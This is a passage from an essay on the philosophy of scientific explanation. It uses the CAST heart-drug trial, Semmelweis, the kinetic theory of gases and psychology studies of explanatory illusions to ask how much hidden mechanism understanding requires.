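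After the 1970s, economists built models from the decisions of individual households and firms, hoping that these models would still hold when policy changed. But many of the models central banks used before the 2008 financial crisis included no banks that could fail, so they were of little help when banks failed. In 2003 Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer compared some of these forward-looking models with older ones that simply extrapolate from the past. The older models fitted the data better, and some of the newer ones were less stable when policy changed. Hall and Sargent believe that Friedman's main claim, that monetary policy has no lasting effect on unemployment, has held up well over fifty years, but that the Phillips curve has not, even as an equation inside the newer models. Lucas's argument shows that a relation can break when people respond to a policy, but not that any particular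 account of their behavior is right.

### Changing the middle link

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward gave a general account of what goes wrong in such cases. On his view, a relation between X and Y is explanatory if we can use it to work out what would happen to Y under an intervention on X. An intervention sets the value of X from outside, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. It must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X or be correlated with other causes of Y. By this test, a falling barometer doesn't explain a storm, because pushing the needle down by hand won't cause one.

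The relation doesn't have to hold under every intervention. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it only up to a limit, but we can still use the law to explain what happens below that limit. Likewise, we may be able to use the Phillips curve to predict the effects of a brief, unexpected rise in inflation, even though we can't use it to predict the effects of a permanent one.

This account partly supports Skinner. Withholding water makes rats drink, and this is a causal explanation as it stands, with nothing in the middle. But the middle link matters once we can change it separately. In the example of the single cause and single effect, three sets of numbers for thirst gave identical drinking frequencies. Suppose we find one treatment that makes every rat thirsty and another that prevents thirst altogether, whether or not the rat has had water. Then the three sets give different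 predictions:

| Drinks after going without water | Drinks otherwise | Drinks if we make every rat thirsty | Drinks if we prevent thirst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the last two columns turn out to be 0.9 and 0.1, we can also work out how often going without water makes a rat thirsty. It is (0.8 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.875, as in the third set. We then know all four hidden numbers, though we needed two new experiments to find them.

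The calculation assumes that our treatments and water deprivation both affect drinking only through thirst. The assumption about deprivation is easy to test. Rats that we have made thirsty should drink the same amount whether or not they had water beforehand. If they don't, deprivation also affects drinking by another route and the diagram is wrong. Naloxone allows the same kind of test for the opioid receptor, because it blocks the receptor while morphine is still in the blood.

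### The heart drugs

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the wrong place, and those with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many cardiologists thought these extra beats were a middle link between the heart attack and sudden death, and one that they could change. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppress the extra beats very well, so it seemed that they would save lives, and doctors were already prescribing them for this purpose.

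The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded, set out to check. Its patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with few symptoms or none. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and only those whose extra beats went down by at least 80% entered the main part of the trial. The investigators then assigned them at random to the drug that had worked or to a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which it was. They stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results in 1991, after an average of ten months:

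| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

Of the patients on the drugs, 8.3% died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. In a follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, 17 of the 665 patients who took it died or had a cardiac arrest in the first two weeks, compared with 3 of the 660 who did not.

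The drug had already suppressed the extra beats in every patient in the main trial, so the first arrow in the diagram, from drug to heartbeat, was sound, and the problem came after it. The extra beats may be like the barometer, a sign of a damaged heart that does no harm by itself, or they may do harm, but less than some other effect of the drugs. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities, because the drugs were not an intervention on the extra beats in Woodward's sense. The usual explanation now is that the drugs slow the electrical signal through the heart, and that in muscle that is scarred or short of blood, a slow signal can circle round and set off a fatal rhythm.

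The cardiologists' mechanism was incomplete, as a defender of mechanisms can fairly point out. They knew that the drugs reduced the extra beats and that the extra beats were associated with death, but they had no evidence that reducing the beats would prevent death. Even so, many experts thought the explanation was complete until the trial. This is a reason for caution about mechanisms in general, because people who accept a mechanism have trouble noticing its gaps.

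### Control without the right mechanism

People can also control things they explain wrongly or not at all. *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* gives the example of manioc, a South American root that contains cyanide. The people who had long eaten it used a slow method of preparation that removes the poison, though they couldn't have explained why it worked. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa but left out the steps that seemed to have no purpose, and people who ate it for years fell ill. Because nobody knew the mechanism, nobody could tell which steps were safe to skip.

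Ignaz Semmelweis had a mechanism, and part of it was wrong. In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students worked in the first and midwives in the second. From 1841 to 1846, 1,989 of the 20,042 women who gave birth in the first clinic died, most of them from childbed fever. That is 9.9%, compared with 3.9% in the second (691 of 17,791). In 1847 a colleague, Jakob Kolletschka, died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the women's. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying particles from corpses to the women on their hands. In May he had everyone in the first clinic wash in a solution of chlorinated lime, which he chose because it got rid of the smell. The figures for the years before and after are:

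| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1846 | 459 deaths in 4,010 births (11.4%) | 105 in 3,754 (2.8%) |
| 1848 | 45 deaths in 3,556 births (1.3%) | 43 in 3,219 (1.3%) |

This was not a randomised trial, and death rates in the clinics had gone up and down before. But the fall was very large, and the gap between the two clinics disappeared.

Semmelweis was right that hands carried something deadly and that chlorine destroyed it, and the washing depended only on those two points. He thought the deadly substance was decaying animal matter, at first only from corpses, but the usual cause is living bacteria.

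Most of Europe's obstetricians did not accept Semmelweis's account in his lifetime, and people often say this was because he couldn't explain how it worked. This explanation has some merit. Carl Levy, who ran a maternity hospital in Copenhagen, objected that the specks of matter under a doctor's fingernails were far too small to kill anyone. His objection would be a good one if the matter were a poison, which gets weaker as it spreads through the body, but it fails for bacteria because they multiply. Without the germ theory, Semmelweis could not give Levy this answer.

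The lack of a good mechanism probably slowed acceptance of Semmelweis's ideas, but it can't be the whole reason. He didn't publish his full account until 1861, and much of it is abuse of his opponents. Many readers of the early reports thought he was blaming only corpses, which made no sense to doctors who saw childbed fever in places where nobody did autopsies. He also insisted on a single cause for a disease that most of his colleagues attributed to many. A number of British doctors already believed that they could carry the fever from one patient to another, and some were washing with chlorine, though they knew no more than Semmelweis did about what they were washing off.

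### Do causal claims in medicine need both kinds of evidence?

Defenders of mechanisms cite Semmelweis, but the sceptics, who cite the heart drugs, have had more influence in official medicine since the 1990s. The evidence-based medicine movement ranks randomised trials above other studies and usually puts reasoning from mechanisms near the bottom.

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson challenged this ranking in 2007. They argued that to establish that A causes B, scientists normally need evidence both that A makes a difference to B and that there is a mechanism by which it does. A correlation alone is not enough because it could come from chance, bias or a common cause. Even if there is a mechanism, its effect could be too weak to notice, or another mechanism could cancel it out, which is one way to describe what happened with the heart drugs.

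Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, replied that this requirement is too strict. Surgeons were right to use ether from the 1840s on, even though we still don't fully understand how general anaesthetics work. He thinks that good comparative studies can be enough on their own, and that many treatments doctors adopted because of a plausible mechanism later proved useless or harmful. He does accept reasoning from mechanisms as evidence if it has no large gaps and allows for the complexity of the body, but he thinks few cases meet this standard.

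Part of the dispute was about words. Phyllis Illari pointed out in 2011 that evidence *of* a mechanism doesn't have to come from a laboratory, and Williamson has since stressed that we can have evidence that some mechanism exists without knowing its details. A large, careful trial can provide this evidence by ruling out the other explanations of a correlation. Ether is then no longer a counterexample, but the claim is also much weaker. If a good trial can supply both kinds of evidence, Howick and Williamson will often give a doctor the same advice.

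They still differ over cases where the trials are poor, missing or impossible. Covid-19 provided examples for each side. Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues argued in 2022 that health authorities should have acted on what physicists knew about how droplets and aerosols move through the air, instead of waiting for trials of masks. But hydroxychloroquine stopped the virus in laboratory cells, and many doctors gave it to patients on that basis. It did not help hospital patients in the British RECOVERY trial, where 27% of those who received it died within 28 days (421 of 1,561), compared with 25% of those who had the usual care (790 of 3,155).

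Cancer research has gone further towards Russo and Williamson's view. The International Agency for Research on Cancer revised its rules in 2019 to give evidence about mechanisms a larger role. In 2023 it classified PFOA, a chemical once commonly used to make non-stick pans, as a cause of cancer in humans, its highest category. The evidence from human cancer cases was limited, and the agency relied on tumours in animals together with strong evidence that the chemical affects the immune system and gene regulation in exposed people.

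The agency relied on a plausible mechanism, as the cardiologists did with the heart drugs, but it had better reason to. Nobody could ethically assign people at random to swallow PFOA for twenty years, whereas a trial of the heart drugs was possible, and doctors could have waited for the results before giving them to thousands of patients. A mistake about PFOA would also do less harm. If the agency is wrong, manufacturers will have replaced a chemical they could have kept, but the cardiologists' mistake killed patients.

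## How much hidden detail does understanding require?

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Nobody could list all their positions, and the list would not help anyone understand why a tyre gets harder on a hot day. The usual explanation refers to the molecules but describes them very roughly, so it is a good case for asking how much of a hidden mechanism we need to know.

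The regularity is the gas law,

pV = nRT

where p is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas (in moles, the chemists' unit) and T the absolute temperature, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273. R is a constant with the same value for every gas. Anyone can check the law with a gauge, a thermometer and a balance, without thinking about molecules. Philosophers often use it to test ideas about explanation. Woody (2013), in *How is the Ideal Gas Law Explanatory?*, compares four conceptions of explanation in this way.

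### From collisions to pressure

Suppose a cubical box with sides of length L holds N molecules, each of mass m. We treat them as points that bounce off the walls without losing speed, and we ignore their collisions with each other.

1. A molecule that approaches a wall at speed u bounces back at speed u, so its momentum (mass times velocity) changes by 2mu.
2. It has to cross the box and return, a distance of 2L, before it hits that wall again. It therefore hits the wall u/2L times a second.
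3. Multiplying these gives its average force on the wall, mu²/L. For all N molecules, the force is Nm/L times the average of u².
4. Pressure is force divided by area, and the wall's area is L². The pressure is therefore Nm/V times the average of u², since L³ is the volume.
5. The molecules move in three dimensions and favour no direction, so the average of u² is a third of the average of v², where v is a molecule's full speed.

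The result is

pV = (1/3) × N × m × (average of v²)

This equation doesn't include temperature, so to get the gas law we have to add that the absolute temperature is proportional to the molecules' average energy of motion, ½mv². This step doesn't follow from the mechanics of a single gas in a box, though Maxwell and others argued for it by considering how two gases share energy when they mix. Once we add it, the right-hand side depends only on the number of molecules and the temperature. Heavy molecules hit harder but move more slowly, and the two effects balance, so R is the same for every gas.

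### What the derivation adds

The derivation shows why heating a sealed box of gas raises the pressure. Warming the gas from 27°C to 90°C raises its absolute temperature by 21%, from 300 K to 363 K, and the molecules move 10% faster. Each molecule then hits the walls 10% harder and 10% more often, so the pressure rises by 21% (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21).

It also gives the speed of the molecules. The total mass Nm divided by V is the density of the gas, so the average of v² is three times the pressure divided by the density. For ordinary air, the square root of this is about 500 metres a second. The Dutch meteorologist Buys Ballot objected in 1858 that a smell should then cross a room at once, when it takes minutes. Rudolf Clausius answered that molecules keep colliding and changing direction. In air they travel, on average, less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions.

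The assumptions in the derivation also show where the gas law should fail. Real molecules take up room and attract each other slightly, and both effects matter more when the gas is crowded. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals allowed for them with the equation

(p + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

where b stands for the room the molecules take up and a for the strength of their attraction. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a one-litre bottle, the gas law gives a pressure of 24.9 bar and van der Waals's equation gives 22.4. The true figure is about 22. In a 25-litre container the two formulas differ by less than half a percent.

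Van der Waals added two constants and fitted them to each gas. One of them, b, is supposed to reflect the size of the molecules, which physicists can also estimate from the viscosity of the gas. For nitrogen, the diameters from the two methods are within about 20% of each other, so b seems to be more than a fitted number.

Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, is also where Maxwell found his most surprising result. Imagine two layers of gas, with the upper one moving faster. Molecules wander between the layers, and those from above carry extra momentum down and drag the lower layer along. Roughly,

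viscosity = (1/3) × density × average speed × distance between collisions

If we let out half the gas, half as many molecules carry momentum from one layer to another. But each one travels twice as far between collisions, so it arrives from a layer whose speed differs by twice as much. The two changes cancel, and the viscosity stays the same.

Maxwell published this in 1860 and noted that the only experiment he knew of seemed to contradict it. He and his wife Katherine then timed how quickly swinging glass discs came to rest in air. The viscosity stayed the same as they lowered the pressure from 30 inches of mercury to half an inch. (It does fall in a near-vacuum, where molecules cross the whole container without colliding.)

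The same experiments contradicted another of Maxwell's predictions. If molecules were hard balls, doubling the absolute temperature should have multiplied the viscosity by 1.4, but his measurements implied that the viscosity would double (later measurements put the factor between 1.4 and 2). He therefore gave up the hard-ball model and supposed that molecules repel each other at a distance. The result about density also follows from this new model, so it did not depend on molecules being hard balls.

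### Fewer facts to accept

The philosopher Michael Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that deriving the gas law from molecules would add nothing to our understanding if that were all we could do with them, because "we would have simply replaced one brute fact with another." He thought the derivation adds understanding because the same assumptions also yield other laws. One is Graham's law, by which hydrogen leaks through a small hole four times as fast as oxygen, whose molecules are 16 times as heavy. Another covers specific heats, the amounts of heat it takes to warm different gases. Since the laws of mechanics also cover planets and falling stones, we can accept one set of laws instead of many separate facts.

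For Friedman, understanding concerns our whole picture of the world. He rejected the idea that explanations work by relating strange things to familiar ones, because most of us are familiar with refrigerators and don't understand them. An explanation can rest on facts as strange as those of quantum mechanics, as long as it reduces the number of basic facts we have to accept. It can replace several mysteries with one, even if critics are right that it doesn't eliminate mystery.

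The kinetic theory explained specific heats less completely than the example suggests, though Friedman did add "within certain limits". For air, the theory in Maxwell's time gave a ratio of 1.33 between the specific heat at constant pressure and that at constant volume, but the measured ratio was 1.41. Maxwell took the failure very seriously, and physicists could not fully explain it until they had quantum mechanics.

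Friedman also needs a way to count facts. Otherwise we could join the gas law, Graham's law and Kepler's laws with "and", and claim to have reduced them to one. His answer was that a statement counts as more than one if we can split it into parts and have separate grounds for accepting each part. But Wesley Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation: Causation and Unification*, pointed out that we can split Newton's law of gravity in this way. The planets support it for pairs of very large bodies, falling apples support it for a large body and a small one, and Henry Cavendish's laboratory experiment supports it for pairs of small ones, so it would count as three laws. The statement that molecules obey the laws of mechanics would presumably split too, into a law about hydrogen, a law about oxygen, and so on. *Explanation = Unification?* modifies Friedman's theory to answer a different objection,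 from Philip Kitcher, but finds serious problems with Friedman's use of separate grounds.

Kitcher kept the idea of unification but counted patterns of argument instead of laws. He proposed that we understand more when we can derive many conclusions with the same few patterns. He required the patterns to be strict, because a loose one, such as "It happened because God wanted it to," can explain any event. The pattern the candidate used for opium and rhubarb in Molière's play is loose in the same way. A derivation from mechanics is strict, since we have to put in masses and forces, and most conclusions we might want do not follow from them.

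### Parts and activities

Salmon thought that unification was only half of what people want from an explanation. They also want to open the black box and see how the thing works, although with a gas, unlike a clock, nobody can simply look inside. (Whether success of this kind shows that the molecules exist is a separate question.)

Salmon gave the example of a helium balloon that moves forward in the cabin of an aeroplane during take-off. One explanation describes a mechanism. The rear wall of the cabin pushes on the air, which becomes denser at the back, and the balloon moves towards the thinner air in front. Another explanation applies a very general law, Einstein's principle that acceleration is equivalent to gravity. A helium balloon rises against gravity, so it should also move against the apparent pull towards the back of the plane. Salmon considered both correct and thought the choice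 between them depends on the audience.

Philosophers known as the new mechanists developed the idea of looking inside a system. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) argued that much of science consists of discovering and describing mechanisms, and found the word "mechanism" in 597 titles and abstracts in *Nature* and its sister journals from 1992 to 1997. Their definition required the parts and activities to produce regular changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), later mechanists dropped this condition to allow for mechanisms that work only once or irregularly, but still required the parts to be organised.

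A gas has parts that do things, but it may seem to have no organisation. Some mechanists count the random motion of its molecules as a kind of organisation, because the pressure on all the walls of the box depends on it. If the molecules moved only from left to right and back, they would press on only two of the six walls. This view is reasonable, though it leaves very little that would count as disorganised.

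Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that mechanists are most opposed to models that give only a rule for getting from inputs to outputs. The gas law by itself is such a model. She objects that far too many models meet the mechanists' own requirements, and that mechanists haven't said clearly enough how to pick out the ones that explain.

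### Sketches and filler terms

Mechanists themselves warn against explanations that only seem to describe a mechanism. Carl Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, distinguishes explaining what a mechanism does from merely modelling it. Ptolemy's models predicted the paths of the planets across the sky without explaining them. Other models are sketches, which leave gaps where parts or activities should be. A visible gap does no harm, but scientists often cover gaps with filler terms such as "activates", "inhibits" or "encodes", which sound like activities without specifying any. One protein can activate another by cutting it, by attaching a phosphate group to it, or by removing something that was blocking it, so someone who has only the word "activates" doesn't know which of these to look for.

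Craver's main case is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. They showed that an impulse occurs when the nerve's membrane lets sodium in and then potassium out, and wrote equations for how easily each passes at a given voltage. From these they calculated that an impulse should travel along a squid's giant nerve fibre at 18.8 metres a second, compared with a measured 21.2. But they had chosen some of the equations to fit their measurements. They made the flow of potassium depend on the fourth power of a quantity, as if four particles all had to be in place before any potassium could pass. They warned that the equations' success was not evidence for this picture. Biologists later found that potassium passes through channels built from four similar units.

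The pharmacologist's account of opium had the same kind of gap. In "morphine inhibits nerve cells," the word "inhibits" was partly filler until physiologists found that the occupied receptor opens potassium channels, which makes the cell less likely to fire. The word still helped them decide where to look, and filler terms like it do harm mainly when people forget that they are filler.

Philosophers also use filler terms. Salmon often wrote that an explanation "exhibits" how an event fits into the patterns of the world. Wright (2012), in *Mechanistic explanation without the ontic conception*, complains that nobody has specified what this exhibiting is. He adds that the usual substitutes, such as "reveal" and "lay bare", are filler terms in Craver's own sense.

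### Seeing what follows

Henk de Regt, a Dutch philosopher of science, distinguishes knowing an explanation by heart from seeing what follows from it. In a 2005 article with Dennis Dieks, he proposed that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Their main example was Ludwig Boltzmann, who began his lectures on gases with a verbal argument that faster molecules strike the walls harder and more often. On this view, understanding depends on both the theory and people's skills, so a theory can be intelligible to one generation and not to another.

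The viscosity result illustrates such skill. Someone who understands the theory can work out in a minute, without any formula, that a thinner gas produces just as much friction, because the longer paths of its molecules compensate for their smaller number. Most people would guess that it produces less.

But false theories can also pass de Regt's test. Around 1800, many chemists thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, whose particles repel each other. They could see at once that heating a gas adds caloric, so the gas should push harder on its container. De Regt accepts that false theories like this one can give real understanding. Friedman and Salmon would require more. The chemists understood caloric theory, and it helped them predict what gases would do, but they did not understand why gases do it. The feeling that one sees how something works is an even less reliable sign of understanding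 than passing de Regt's test.

### What can we leave out?

The derivation of the gas law leaves out nearly everything about the molecules, and it falsely assumes that they are points and never collide with one another. If explaining a phenomenon means describing the parts and activities that produce it, these omissions and false assumptions look like defects.

Michael Strevens argued in *Depth* (2008) that leaving out irrelevant detail makes an explanation better. He starts with a complete causal account of an event, then removes details or makes them less specific as long as the account still implies that the event will occur. What remains is what made a difference to the event, and only that belongs in the explanation. An explanation of a gas's pressure, for example, omits the exact path of each molecule, because the pressure would be the same if the molecules took other paths. Even the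 false assumption that molecules never collide is useful, because it shows readers that collisions don't matter to the gas law.

Collisions matter a great deal to viscosity, though, because the formula includes the average distance a molecule travels between them. So which details of a gas are relevant depends on what we want to explain.

Salmon gives an everyday example of how much detail an explanation can leave out. A mother locked the brakes on her baby's carriage and later found that the baby had rocked it some way down the hall. A friend who had studied physics advised her to leave the brakes off, and the carriage then hardly moved. To understand why, it is enough to know that with the brakes off there is almost nothing outside the carriage to push against, so its momentum cannot build up, whatever the baby does. We could also add up every push between the baby and the carriage, but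 we don't need to.

In 2014, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice went further, arguing that some models explain even though they don't describe the relevant parts accurately, because we can show that most details are irrelevant. Their main example is a computer model in which points hop around a grid and bounce off each other by simple rules. No real fluid consists of points on a grid, but from a distance the points flow through a pipe just as a real fluid does, fastest in the middle. Batterman and Rice want to know why fluids as different as water and air, and even this model, flow alike, and we couldn't learn that by tracing every molecule in a glass of water.

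Marc Lange replied that the model does share features with real fluids, and that these features provide the explanation. For example, its points conserve momentum when they collide. The model also produces the right flow on a triangular grid but not on a square one, where the flow depends too much on direction. This is a good reason to think that the model works because of what it shares with real fluids. But Batterman and Rice are right that someone has to show why the shared features are enough.

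For the gas law, we can use the mechanism to show why molecular details don't matter at large volumes. In van der Waals's equation, the terms for the attraction between molecules and for their size become negligible as the volume grows, so the differences between hydrogen and carbon dioxide become negligible too. A mechanist can explain why the details are irrelevant, but has to know something about them to do it.

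Several critics, including Batterman and Rice, took mechanists to believe that more detail always makes a better explanation. The mechanists' talk of filling in sketches does suggest this. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that Craver denies it and points to his earlier remarks that scientists often have good practical reasons to leave details out. In a longer reply in 2020, he and David Kaplan argued that mechanists had never valued detail as such. In their view, it is better to know more of the *relevant* details, meaning those that make a difference to the phenomenon, while irrelevant ones can make an explanation worse.

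This brings Craver and Kaplan close to Strevens, but they still differ over whether a short explanation is complete. Craver and Kaplan can say that a physicist who knows about the attraction between molecules knows more about why a real gas has its pressure, even if she leaves the attraction out of her lecture. Strevens can answer that if her question is why dilute gases obey pV = nRT, she hasn't left anything out. Both seem right, because they are answering different questions.

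### A link that makes no difference

Suppose someone adds a step to the kinetic theory, claiming that heat first raises molecules' "vigour", which then makes them move faster. Vigour has no other role in physics, and since temperature fixes vigour and vigour fixes speed, all the theory's predictions stay the same.

Friedman would call this a loss, because we now have to accept two laws, one linking temperature to vigour and another linking vigour to speed, where one law was enough. Kitcher would note that the new theory needs a longer argument to reach the same conclusions. Strevens would remove the vigour, since the rest of the account implies the rise in pressure without it. Batterman and Rice would consider it one more irrelevant detail. De Regt would ask whether vigour helps anyone see what a gas will do. It might help someone who likes the picture, but it would not lead them to expect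 anything new.

Salmon and the mechanists would first ask whether vigour exists. If it does, and it lies between heat and speed, a full description of how a gas works has to include it, even though it unifies nothing. Craver and Kaplan would add that vigour is relevant only if changing it while holding the temperature fixed would change the pressure. The theory gives no way to test this, so for now "vigour" is a filler term.

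That could change if vigour turned out to matter elsewhere. The spin of molecules, for example, does not affect the gas law, because pressure depends only on how fast they travel from place to place. A physicist who cared only about pressure could have dismissed spin as an idle addition, but it takes up some of the heat added to a gas, so nobody can explain the specific heat of air without it.

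## Why do people find hidden mechanisms convincing?

The "vigour" of molecules adds nothing to the kinetic theory of gases, but some people would probably find the theory more satisfying with it. Psychologists have been testing such preferences for about twenty-five years by asking people to rate explanations, or their own understanding of something, and comparing the ratings with how good the explanations are or how much the people know.

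### How does a zipper work?

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants, who in the first study were Yale graduate students, rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things work, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Afterward they rated their understanding lower. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't fully account for it.

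Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people notice a device's visible parts and overlook the hidden ones, or mistake knowing what the device does for knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English encourages this mistake. Someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves.

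The illusion seems to come partly from forgetting that there are hidden parts, so it is not quite a fondness for hidden mechanisms. It is also not evidence against the mechanisms themselves, since a zipper does have a mechanism, which an engineer can describe.

Psychologists usually assumed that the ratings fall because people who try to explain a zipper discover gaps in what they know about zippers. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this by having each person explain one thing but re-rate six. In two of the three experiments, some participants explained nothing and copied out a description of a bedroom instead. The table gives the average drop on the seven-point scale:

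| | Item they had explained | Items they had not explained | People who explained nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | no such group |
| Experiment 2 (327 people) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Experiment 3 (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

For the items people had explained, the effect sizes (Cohen's d, the drop in ratings divided by their spread) were small, at 0.20, 0.19 and 0.11. Trying to explain how a helicopter flies also made people less sure that they understood zippers. In the third experiment, explaining devices even made people less sure that they understood snow, earthquakes and trade with China. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining a different item has a larger effect, because the pattern varied from item to item.

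Part of the drop in self-ratings seems to be a general loss of confidence, and part comes from being asked twice, so the drop does not measure the gaps people found in their knowledge of zippers. They may still have overrated themselves to begin with, but the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists, too, sometimes overestimate how detailed and coherent their understanding is. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) reports recent views that they may not differ much from laypeople in this. The cardiologists who were sure that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives are a plausible example.

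### Adding a brain

The experiments on irrelevant neuroscience come closer to testing whether people like posited mechanisms for bad reasons. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues described psychological findings to people and asked them to rate an explanation of each from −3 to 3. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some participants read versions that also attributed the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe.

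These were the average ratings from 81 people with no training in the subject:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanations | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bad explanations | −0.73 | 0.16 |

Adding irrelevant neuroscience barely changed the ratings of good explanations, but it raised the ratings of circular ones by 0.89 of a point, enough to make them mildly satisfying. In a second study, 22 students in a neuroscience course also preferred explanations with the irrelevant material, and they still did at the end of the course. The 48 experts in the third study showed no such preference, and they rated good explanations lower when these included irrelevant neuroscience.

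The sentence about the frontal lobe adds a link M between A and B and gives M a location. It doesn't specify how the circuits would produce this particular mistake, so it explains no more than the circular sentence it accompanies. Novices apparently found the circularity harder to notice when the explanation mentioned the brain. The frontal lobes may well be involved, and the experiment doesn't show that the link is imaginary. Novices still preferred good explanations to bad ones with or without the neuroscience, as did the students and the experts.

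In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015), Deena Weisberg, Emily Hopkins and Jordan Taylor investigated why adding neuroscience makes an explanation more convincing. One possible reason is that it makes the explanation longer, and their first study, with 322 people, found that people do prefer longer explanations. But neuroscience also had an effect separate from length. In the second study, 255 people chose between a good explanation and a bad one. They usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain. The third study, with 159 people, found that plain references to the brain were as convincing as technical terms.

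The evidence that pictures of brains persuade people is much weaker. In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that students rated the reasoning in articles about brain research more highly when a brain image accompanied the text. Martha Farah and Cayce Hook objected in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* that the images conveyed information the comparison articles lacked, which gave readers a legitimate reason to be more persuaded. They found little support for the idea that such images have undue influence. Robert Michael and colleagues ran ten experiments with about 2,000 people and estimated that an image raises agreement by only about 0.07 on a four-point scale. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues compared explanations with no neuroscience, with irrelevant neuroscience, and with irrelevant neuroscience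 plus an image. The irrelevant text raised the ratings, but adding an image did not raise them further.

The effect of the text also depends on what readers already believe. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, had people read a newspaper article about an invented neuroscience study. Readers found the neuroscience persuasive if the result agreed with their views, and criticised the same study if it didn't. A hidden mechanism may therefore do more to reassure people who already accept a claim than to persuade those who reject it.

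### Smaller parts, longer answers and empty names

Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor asked in 2016 whether information about the brain is special in making explanations more appealing. They wrote good and circular explanations of findings from several sciences and added irrelevant information to some of them from the science one level down. An explanation in biology might mention chemistry, and one in psychology might mention the brain. People preferred the explanations that referred to smaller parts or more basic processes. Hopkins and her colleagues concluded that the appeal of neuroscience is one example of a more general preference for reductive detail.

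*Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015) had reached a different conclusion, that the bias is specific to neuroscience and may come from a belief that the brain is the best explanation of anything mental. The two conclusions may be compatible. Neuroscience is the science one level below psychology, so a preference for explanations that refer to smaller parts and a preference for explanations that refer to the brain would favor the same explanation of a psychological finding. The result from the other sciences suggests that the brain is not the only thing that has this appeal.

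*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features that make an explanation more satisfying without making it better. People prefer explanations that are longer or that give natural phenomena a purpose. Carly Giffin, Daniel Wilkenfeld and Tania Lombrozo showed that people also prefer explanations that include an empty name for the thing being explained, such as the "dormitive virtue" that Molière's candidate uses to explain why opium causes sleep. Molière's audience laughed at the candidate, but they already knew from the play that he was a fool. Participants in an experiment might rate the same kind of answer fairly well.

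Ordinary conversational habits explain some of this. People usually mention a detail because they think it matters, and name something because others have found it worth naming. A listener who hears about the frontal lobe can reasonably assume that someone has found it relevant. The experimenters broke this convention by deliberately adding irrelevant details. Participants who assumed the details were relevant were wrong, but the same assumption may serve them well elsewhere.

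### One disease or two?

In experiments published in 2007, Lombrozo told participants about an alien with two symptoms, which could be explained by one disease that causes both or by two diseases that each cause one. When nothing else distinguished the explanations, participants preferred the single disease, whereas they should have preferred two if people simply liked positing hidden causes.

Lombrozo then told people how common the diseases were. If the single disease affects 1 alien in 1,000, and each of the other two independently affects 1 in 20, an alien has both common diseases with probability 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 400. Having both is then more than twice as likely as having the rare one, but many people would still have diagnosed the single disease. The pair had to be roughly four times as likely before people were as willing to choose it as the single disease. Some people who chose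 an unlikely single disease later overestimated how common it was. Most people chose two diseases when the odds strongly and clearly favoured two.

This preference for one hidden cause has some basis, since a single cause often explains several effects and a doctor rarely knows exactly how common each disease is. But Lombrozo's participants knew how common the diseases were and still gave that information too little weight.

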